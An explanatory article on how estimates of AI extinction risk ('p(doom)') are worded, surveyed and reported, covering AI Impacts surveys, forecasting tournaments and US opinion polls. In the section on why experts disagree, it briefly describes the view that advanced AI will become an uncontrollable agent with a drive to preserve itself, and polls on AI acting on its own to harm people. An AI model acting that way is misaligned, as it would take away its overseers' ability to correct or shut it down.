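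A probability draws attention to the event it describes. "A 90% chance that humanity survives" expresses the same credence as "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone", assuming nothing else would kill us, but it sounds much more hopeful. Anyone who asks for a p(doom) has already chosen to focus on the disaster. Teigen suggests that people who want to be balanced may have to alternate between the two descriptions. An interviewer could do this by also asking for the chance of survival.

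Speakers also choose a phrase's direction to correct what they think the listener believes. People tend to call an event "probable" when its probability has risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" when it has fallen from 90% to 60%. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, mentions protesters' posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". A researcher who puts the probability at 10% may answer "probably not" when asked about such a poster, but might tell a politician who has never considered the subject that there is a real chance. A journalist who hears both remarks could easily conclude that the researcher has changed their mind or is being evasive.

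"Not zero" is an extreme example, because it points towards the disaster while conveying almost nothing about how likely it is. A headline about Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind presents the phrase as a warning: *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out humanity are "not zero"* (Royle, 2026). If the phrase is taken literally, all five people in the table could say it, and so could someone who puts the risk at one in a billion.

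A phrase can also have a stronger effect when more than one person uses it. When two financial analysts both call a rise in share prices "rather likely", listeners conclude that it is "quite likely". If both instead say that a rise is "not completely certain", listeners think it less likely than they would after hearing either analyst alone. Listeners who hear several AI researchers each speak of "a real possibility" of extinction might therefore think it more probable than any of the researchers does.

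Teigen and Brun (2003) found that when an event happens, a phrase that points towards it seems more correct than one that points away from it, even when people take both to mean the same probability. If everyone is alive in 2036, "probably not" will look like the better forecast and "there's a real chance" will look like a false alarm, even if both speakers put the probability at 10%.

In three studies, *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* found that people associate numbers with fixed uncertainties and words with ones that can change. This gives some support to Nielsen's worry that talk of p(doom) encourages fatalism, although the studies measured people's associations, not what they did about a danger. Grammar may matter as well. The estimate is somebody's opinion, and "I'd say 10%" makes it sound like one, while "There is a 10% chance" makes it sound like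 a fact about the world.

### Pensions and aeroplanes

In September 2026, several journalists wondered whether people should still save for retirement. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked, half joking, why anyone would invest in a pension given those odds. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* gave "Not really" as its answer to whether AI could kill us all, and told its readers to keep saving.

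GZERO Media's advice is sound even for someone who accepts the 10%. That person has a 90% chance of not being killed by AI, and will want the money if they live to retire. A 10% chance of extinction makes a pension somewhat less valuable, but far from pointless. In this case, people can reach the right decision more easily from "probably not" than from the number.

Accepting answers such as "probably not" also gives a fairer picture of the person who answers. The newsletter Slow Boring complains that optimists call everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why these "doomers" don't behave like people who believe the world is doomed. Many of them don't believe the world is doomed. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance expects to grow old, and someone who gives it 30% may too, but other people hear either number as a prediction of death. An interviewer who accepts only a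 percentage gives them no chance to say which outcome they expect.

For other decisions, "probably not" is close to useless. Suppose a passenger asks whether a plane will crash, and the engineer, who knows there is a 10% chance that it will, answers "probably not". The answer is true, but the passenger would be furious to learn about the 10%. The engineer could have given the same answer about a plane with a one in ten million chance of crashing.

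The two kinds of answer therefore suit different people. Someone planning their retirement mostly needs to know what will happen, and can do little about the risk. A government deciding whether to let companies train more powerful models needs to know how big the risk is, and "probably not" would be a poor reason to let them go ahead. Psychologists have found that people generally prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, though they care less about receiving numbers when nobody knows the probability precisely, as is the case with extinction.

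### Ranges and refusals

Some people won't give a number. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who declined to give an interviewer his. He said that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking people for off-the-cuff numbers implies that the numbers matter more than they do. His reply is honest, but the listener still doesn't know whether he sees a serious danger.

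The post recommends that most people give a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y%", on the grounds that they can't justify anything more precise. Budescu and Wallsten have similarly argued that an estimate should be about as precise as the knowledge behind it. The post also recommends ranges over phrases such as "probably not" and "very unlikely", because people mean different things by those phrases. The experiments on intelligence reports support this.

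Ranges can mislead too. A person who says "5% to 20%" might mean that their credence changes from day to day, that evidence for any figure outside the range would surprise them, or that 10% is their best guess and they want to sound modest. Listeners often treat every value in a range as equally likely. People also set ranges inconsistently. When researchers asked software developers how long various tasks would take, the developers gave equally wide ranges whether they were supposed to be 50%, 75% or 90% sure of them. A reporter can also quote just one end, as Al-Sibai did when Christiano gave 10% to 20%.

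When someone gives only one end of a range, their choice of end again affects how the answer sounds. Someone whose credence is 15% can truthfully say "more than 10%" or "less than 20%", but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Similarly, "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests a disappointing turnout. Listeners also tend to assume that the true value is close to the one they heard, since a speaker with a much higher figure in mind would have given a higher number. Most people will therefore take Hubinger's ">10%" to mean a little over 10%.

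### A number with a phrase

Another option is to give both a number and a phrase. Putting the official range in brackets was by far the most effective format in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. They also describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts wrote things like "very unlikely (1/10)" in their reports between 2004 and 2011. The analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think they had calculated the numbers scientifically. They got used to it, and the head of the unit reported that people paid more attention to the judgements as a result.

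The order of the words and the number seems to matter. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, who asked people to name an outcome that fitted a description. Given "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)", people tended to pick an outcome at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if the number weren't there. Given "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. People apparently give most weight to whatever comes first. This suggests that someone who thinks the chance is 10% would do better to say "about 10%, so probably not" than to put "probably not" first, although nobody seems to have tested this with a question about extinction.

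The phrase can also emphasise the same outcome as the number. Wennerberg quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in November 2026 that there was "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that problems with misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year. That outcome includes death, enslavement and collateral damage such as major wars. Both the phrase and the number describe the chance of disaster, so readers have to work out for themselves that Shlegeris gives an 80% chance of it not happening. He could have written "probably not (maybe 20%)" to express the same credence, but the phrase he chose shows that he wants readers to worry. Wennerberg, however, complains that the warning was lost among dry qualifications.

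Bloomberg gave a fuller answer in a September 2026 article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. It said the best answer to whether AI is going to kill us all is that nobody knows, and the second-best is "probably not", but the odds remain worryingly high. This is much better than "10%" or "probably not" alone, because it conveys how little anyone knows, tells readers what to expect, and makes clear that expecting to survive is no reason to ignore the danger. The people at 10% and 30% in the table could both agree with it.

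Its weak point is "worryingly high", which could mean almost anything. Readers had seen Hubinger's figure earlier in the article and might have assumed that Bloomberg meant something similar. The numbers that followed were much lower and concerned a milder outcome, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave that a 0.1% chance by 2030. Bloomberg argued that even one in a thousand is far from reassuring, since people take great care to avoid risks that are much less likely and less harmful. To judge that argument, readers need the number, which appears several paragraphs below the answer. Someone who repeats the answer to a friend will probably leave the number out.

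## What AI researchers and forecasters were asked, and what they said

In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from AI Impacts, a research group in California that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. None of its questions was about extinction alone. In 2023 the group gave different wordings to randomly chosen researchers, so its results show how much wording affects the answers of people who know the technology well.

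### Three wordings in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but about 1,600 didn't work. In October 2023 they invited the rest to take part, offering $50 or a donation to charity, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied.

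Each person got one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline. The last column of the table comes from the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
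|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about losing control drew higher estimates than the general one, although it covers fewer ways for things to go wrong. Losing control of AI systems is one way for AI advances to destroy humanity. Another is that people stay in control of their AI systems and use them to make a virus or set up a permanent dictatorship. So

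P(loss of control causes the disaster) ≤ P(AI advances cause the disaster)

Anyone who answered 10% to the control question and 5% to the general one would be rating one way an outcome could happen as more likely than the outcome itself.

No respondent contradicted themselves in this way, because each saw only one of the questions. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held nearly the same views on average, and the control group's mean should have been lower, but it was 3.2 percentage points higher. Given how widely the answers varied, random assignment alone would produce a gap that big less than 1% of the time. The control group's mean was also higher in 2022 (20.5% against 15.7%), though each group had only about 150 people.

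One explanation, from Tversky and Koehler's theory, is that naming a cause brings reasons to mind. Another is that some people may have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only how likely it would be to end in disaster. That would be a conditional probability, which can be higher than the overall one without contradiction. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The medians make the effect look bigger than it was. The control question's median was twice as high, but the share of people answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. That small rise doubled the median because so many people give round numbers.

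Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two points, which could be chance. Perhaps most respondents expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or paid little attention to the deadline.

### The same people, a much lower number

AI Impacts also asked every respondent to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question, but the mean was only 9%.

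The mean for the worst category was little more than half of the general question's 16.2%. This is odd, because the worst category includes extinction, and the question assumes that people will build very powerful AI, which ought to make extinction by AI more likely. Grace and colleagues treat the answers to the two kinds of question as broadly similar, which is truer of the medians than of the means.

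The format may explain much of the difference. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes sees all the alternatives and must take points from good outcomes to give more to bad ones, while someone filling in a single box sees only the disaster. Some respondents may also have considered disempowerment only "on balance bad". A journalist could have reported an average of either 9% or 19% from the same survey.

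The five boxes also give information that a single p(doom) leaves out. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of them would presumably have told a reporter that they expected AI to turn out well.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

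The median answer to the general question had doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with about 47% in 2023. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but saying that their estimate had doubled would overstate the change.

The wide-ranging answers that Hanania reproduces come from this survey. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider can't defer to the experts. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is trying to make the risk far smaller. Both seem partly right to me, depending on the listener's purpose. The answers vary too much to settle what will happen, but that may not matter much to someone who thinks even 2% is intolerable.

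When opinions are this spread out, the method of averaging matters too. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example with two forecasters who answer 1% and 10%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%. An alternative is to turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the two odds, take the square root and turn the result back into a probability. This average falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, so it gives much more weight to very low answers. But a single answer of 0% makes it zero whatever the other answers are, and surveys of AI researchers contain many zeros. Adamczewski mainly advises reporting the range that holds the middle half of the answers along with any average. For the general public, "half of the researchers answered between 1% and 25%" would be a better summary of the 2024 survey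 than either 10% or 18%.

The survey probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, whose opinions many readers would most like to hear, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes 12 video interviews with company staff that the non-profit Palisade Research published after Coxon resigned. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had declined to give a figure on another occasion, put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree and that safety teams are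 over-represented, so the interviews don't make up for the gap in the survey.

### Who replies, and how hard they think

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey from researchers AI Impacts had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, complaining that the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her with extra work. She suspected that the people who replied were more junior or keener to be heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main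 AI ethics conferences.

Others objected that some of AI Impacts' funding comes from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the danger from AI. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went towards payments to respondents, which were meant to reduce bias.

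Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question with the 100-year deadline because, according to the FAQ, the rest received one of the other two questions. Some readers had assumed that the rest refused to answer. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end of the survey. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

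The views of the 85% who never replied are harder to know. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average researcher and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so more replies from them would have raised the survey's estimates. As for Mitchell's suspicion about junior researchers, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought extremely bad outcomes were.

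The best evidence that worried people were not overrepresented among respondents comes from those with no special interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked everyone surveyed how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have thought so little about a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to promote a view on it.

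This result also supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents weren't analyzing the risk carefully. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what many of them write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered. This can show whether people understand a question, but it doesn't make up for analysis they haven't done.

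AI Impacts gives a good reason to doubt that 5% stands for a minute probability, though the institute's experiment with "1 in X" answers might suggest that it does. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%. It would also be strange if researchers who answered 5% meant almost zero, while the many who answered 10%, 25% or 50% meant what they wrote. This doesn't show whether those who answered 5% could as easily have answered 2% or 10%.

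Van Erven's request for a mechanism would be hard to meet without creating another bias. The control question did name a cause, and people gave higher answers to it. A long list of causes might have raised the answers further.

Researchers' behaviour is another reason for caution about their survey answers. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes the calm of AI researchers on social media as "wildly out of step" with a survey in which half of them gave a 10% chance or more of existential catastrophe. A reader replied that the survey answers might not be the researchers' considered views. But people can sincerely hold a view and go on working as before, as Hubinger does, so the researchers' calm doesn't settle whether their answers were considered.

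AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for the same chance with every *occupation* was 2116. It's hard to see how machines could do all tasks 69 years before they can do all jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, cites this gap as a sign that wording strongly affects experts' answers. It also warns that the surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

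Grace still has two reasons for asking. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. Governments also have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and she would rather they heard the guesses of thousands of informed people than relied on unstated ones. The survey is strong evidence for her claim that concern is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that the chance of extinction is near 5% or 10%. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability people meant for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

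### Why experts disagree

A survey of probabilities shows how much respondents disagree but not why. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the reasons by asking 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements. He had emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. A person's p(doom) may therefore depend largely on whether they expect AI to be a tool or an agent.

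Agreement with a statement can be as hard to interpret as a percentage. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2%, and has read about people who put it at 50%, can sensibly think that it is both exaggerated and worth worrying about. The same respondents could seem worried or skeptical depending on which result a reporter quoted.

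Field also found that many experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

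The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's sample included about ten safety researchers, who were both worried and familiar with the subject. Most of them came from a fellowship programme he belonged to.

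He tested whether arguments change minds. Each participant read one of three short warnings about advanced technology or, for comparison, a short, ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and reading one short passage is a weak test of whether knowledge makes people worry. The Harvard audience's views shifted more after nearly an hour of argument, though they had chosen to attend.

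### How "plausible" is a catastrophe?

In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible a major risk from AI was. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the two surveys' questions and samples were too different to measure by how much.

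Asking researchers whether extinction is "plausible" can show whether they take the possibility seriously, but not how likely they think it is. Some people call an event plausible if it could happen without a miracle, and others only if they half expect it. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 2% might therefore call it plausible, while a colleague who puts it at 10% might not.

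In 2022, 327 natural language processing researchers were asked whether they agreed that it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Because the statement contained both "plausible" and "could", even someone who thought such a catastrophe very unlikely could have agreed. Those who disagreed may have thought the chance was practically zero, or may just have disliked the comparison with nuclear war.

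### A tournament of arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better answers by defining the events precisely, giving people months to think and requiring them to explain their reasoning. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. They next joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

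The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report. The last column shows how much each median might have differed if the institute had happened to recruit other people of the same kind.

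| Group | Median | Likely range of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biology specialists | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk specialists | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI specialists' median probability that AI would kill nearly everyone was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median. But there were so few AI specialists that their figure is very uncertain, and the low end of their range overlaps the high end of the superforecasters'. The median probability of a catastrophe, in which AI kills a tenth of humanity, was 12% among AI specialists and about 2% among superforecasters. Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe several times more likely than AI killing nearly everyone. A reporter who called both outcomes "doom" could give the AI specialists' estimate as either 3%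 or 12%.

Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, although the institute rewarded people for persuading others. The institute's smaller 2023 project had the same result, and its participants understood each other's arguments well. So it seems unlikely that researchers and forecasters disagree mainly because they haven't heard the other side explained.

For distant questions, such as those about 2100, the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer, so they earned nothing for being sure that everyone else was wrong.

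Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Participants had estimated the chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and specialists had given 24.6%.

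Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so. AI researchers seem to have been surprised too. The year by which their combined forecast put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 50% moved from 2060 in the 2022 AI Impacts survey to 2047 in the survey a year later.

These misses are a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that depend on AI developing slowly, but a weaker reason to distrust low estimates based on other beliefs. A superforecaster may think that killing every human would be extremely hard even for a very capable AI, or that governments would step in first, and a mathematics contest doesn't test either belief.

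### The institute's expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular rounds. Panel members forecast specific events and explain their reasoning, and the institute scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known. Readers can use these scores to judge the panel's accuracy, but only on questions whose answers eventually become clear.

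So far, forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI. In the November and December 2025 round, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results on such tests had been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations. The experts also disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous math problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

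Even the Forecasting Research Institute has misreported one of its own questions. It described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one with "rapid" progress, and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute's report presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a note on *Introducing LEAP*.

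The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose an expert is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the rapid scenario and a slower one, slightly closer to the slower one, but expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid one. This expert predicts a 23% share for the rapid scenario while giving it almost no chance of coming true. Another expert may see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist chooses the rapid scenario, and expect no one to choose it otherwise. This expert also predicts an average share of 23%, but only in this second case can the number be read as a probability.

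In late spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. The median superforecaster gave this a 0.1% chance by 2030, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried. Such a catastrophe includes everyone dying, so that forecaster's probability of AI killing everyone by 2030 can't be above 0.1%.

The figure is far lower than the estimate of about 2% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, but that estimate covered a longer period, to 2100. Spread evenly over the years, both come to between 0.02% and 0.03% a year. An even spread is a crude assumption for AI, and the two groups weren't identical, but the lower figure isn't evidence that superforecasters have become less worried.

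A broader definition of catastrophe can produce much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, but only five did if people took practical steps to reduce the risks. The comparison shows how much these experts thought human choices mattered, which an overall probability would have hidden. But the study counted more than a million deaths, or a loss of more than $100 billion, as catastrophic. A single very destructive hurricane can cost that much, so these experts' "more than 10%" refers to a very different outcome from Hubinger's.

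## What opinion polls ask the public

Pollsters usually ask the general public to choose from a few worded answers, such as "somewhat likely" or "very concerned", rather than to give a percentage. They then add together the shares of people who chose the stronger answers. In the year to October 2026, American polls produced totals from 27% to 73%, and a careless reader could mistake any of them for the share of Americans who expect AI to end humanity.

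In October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity" and got 53%, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025). The following summer, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of voters thought extinction likely. Three more polls followed within weeks of Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results of one, which the research firm Public First ran for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover the other two. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos asked about extinction again, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose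 more data centers*.

| Poll | Date | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 adults, online | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How much risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
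| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether they worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most do |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | Adults on an Ipsos panel | How high the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI is | 33% high |

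The wording may explain some of the drop from 53% to 27%. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct", and some people who called the former likely may have been thinking of lost jobs or friendships. But the two polls were also seven months apart and covered different people. Registered voters are older on average than adults in general, and in 2023 YouGov found that 29% of people 65 and over were concerned about AI ending the human race, against 62% of those under 30.

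The news changed between polls too. Public First began its interviews five days after Coxon's post, when his warning was getting wide news coverage, whereas The Argument had finished its poll three months before the post. The pollsters also reach people differently. YouGov surveys volunteers who signed up for online surveys, while the Quinnipiac University Poll has interviewers call random telephone numbers and sometimes texts people a link to a web survey. So the differences between these polls' results can't show how much the wording matters. Measuring that effect requires a split-ballot experiment, like the one in which AI Impacts gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups of AI researchers.

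### Four headlines from one poll

Public First offered people several levels of risk, and 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that another 15% saw a low risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% gave no answer. An editor could add up these answers in at least four ways.

| Answers counted | Total | Possible headline |
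|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | "One in six Americans almost certain of AI doom" |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% | "More than a third see significant risk that AI destroys humanity" |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | "Most Americans see real risk that AI destroys humanity" |
| Any risk at all | 78% | "Nearly four in five say AI could destroy humanity" |

An editor who wanted to calm readers could instead report that 48% of Americans see a moderate risk at most. Leaving out people who gave no answer would raise the 63% figure to 74% (63/85).

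Politico itself chose the 63% figure. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes it as writing that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, that describes the 78%, since people who see a low risk also think it could happen. Common Dreams said the same 63% "fear" the outcome, and Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. There is a majority only if you count the 26% who chose "moderate", a word that doesn't suggest terror.

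The choice of cut-off also affects whether Trump and Harris voters appear to differ. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group chose "almost certain". Adding those who saw a significant risk brings the totals to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters.

Even the 17% is hard to interpret, because it's unclear what these people are almost certain of. Landymore writes that they are almost certain AI "could" wipe us out, while The Blaze writes that they believe it almost certainly *will*. Someone who is sure that AI could kill everyone may still put the chance at 1%. The other answers don't clear this up, since "significant" and "moderate" describe the size of a risk, while "almost certain" describes how likely something is.

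If all 17% did mean that extinction is at least 95% likely, the public's average p(doom) would be at least about 16% (0.17 × 95%), even if everyone else answered zero. That is about the same as the mean answer of AI researchers in 2023. It's possible that they all meant this, but such a large group of people who are nearly sure of extinction ought to be easier to notice in everyday life.

### What "concerned" can mean

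In spring 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned, 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% weren't sure. Those results are now old, but Quinnipiac asked the same kind of question in 2026, and it has the same weakness.

A person can take "How concerned are you?" as a question about how likely the outcome is or how bad it would be. Suppose Ana puts the chance of extinction at 1% and answers "very concerned", because everyone she loves would die. Ben puts it at 30% but answers "not very concerned", because he thinks nobody can do anything about it and has stopped worrying. Both are telling the truth, but a journalist who treats their answers as forecasts will conclude that Ana thinks extinction is more likely than Ben does.

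Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so anyone who answers based on how bad it would be will say "very concerned", however unlikely they think it is. Quinnipiac's question was about whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, and people can be concerned about a potential threat while expecting humanity to deal with it.

The 73% also includes people whose main fear is what other people will do with AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Reporters therefore can't assume that everyone in the 73% fears an AI takeover.

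The share of people who said they were concerned rose from 46% in the 2023 YouGov poll to 73% in the 2026 Quinnipiac poll. Some of the rise is because only about 2% of people gave Quinnipiac no answer, while 13% told YouGov they weren't sure. But even if all of that 13% had said they were concerned, the 2023 total would have been 59%, still 14 points lower than in 2026. Some of that gap may come from the softer wording or from talking to an interviewer, but some probably comes from a real change of opinion, given what happened between the two polls.

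Reporters often describe concern as expectation. The CBS News article says that most Americans *worry* that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but the network's video about the same poll, presented by Salvanto, is titled *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*. Its viewers may never read the article. Neither version is specifically about extinction, since harm covers far more than that.

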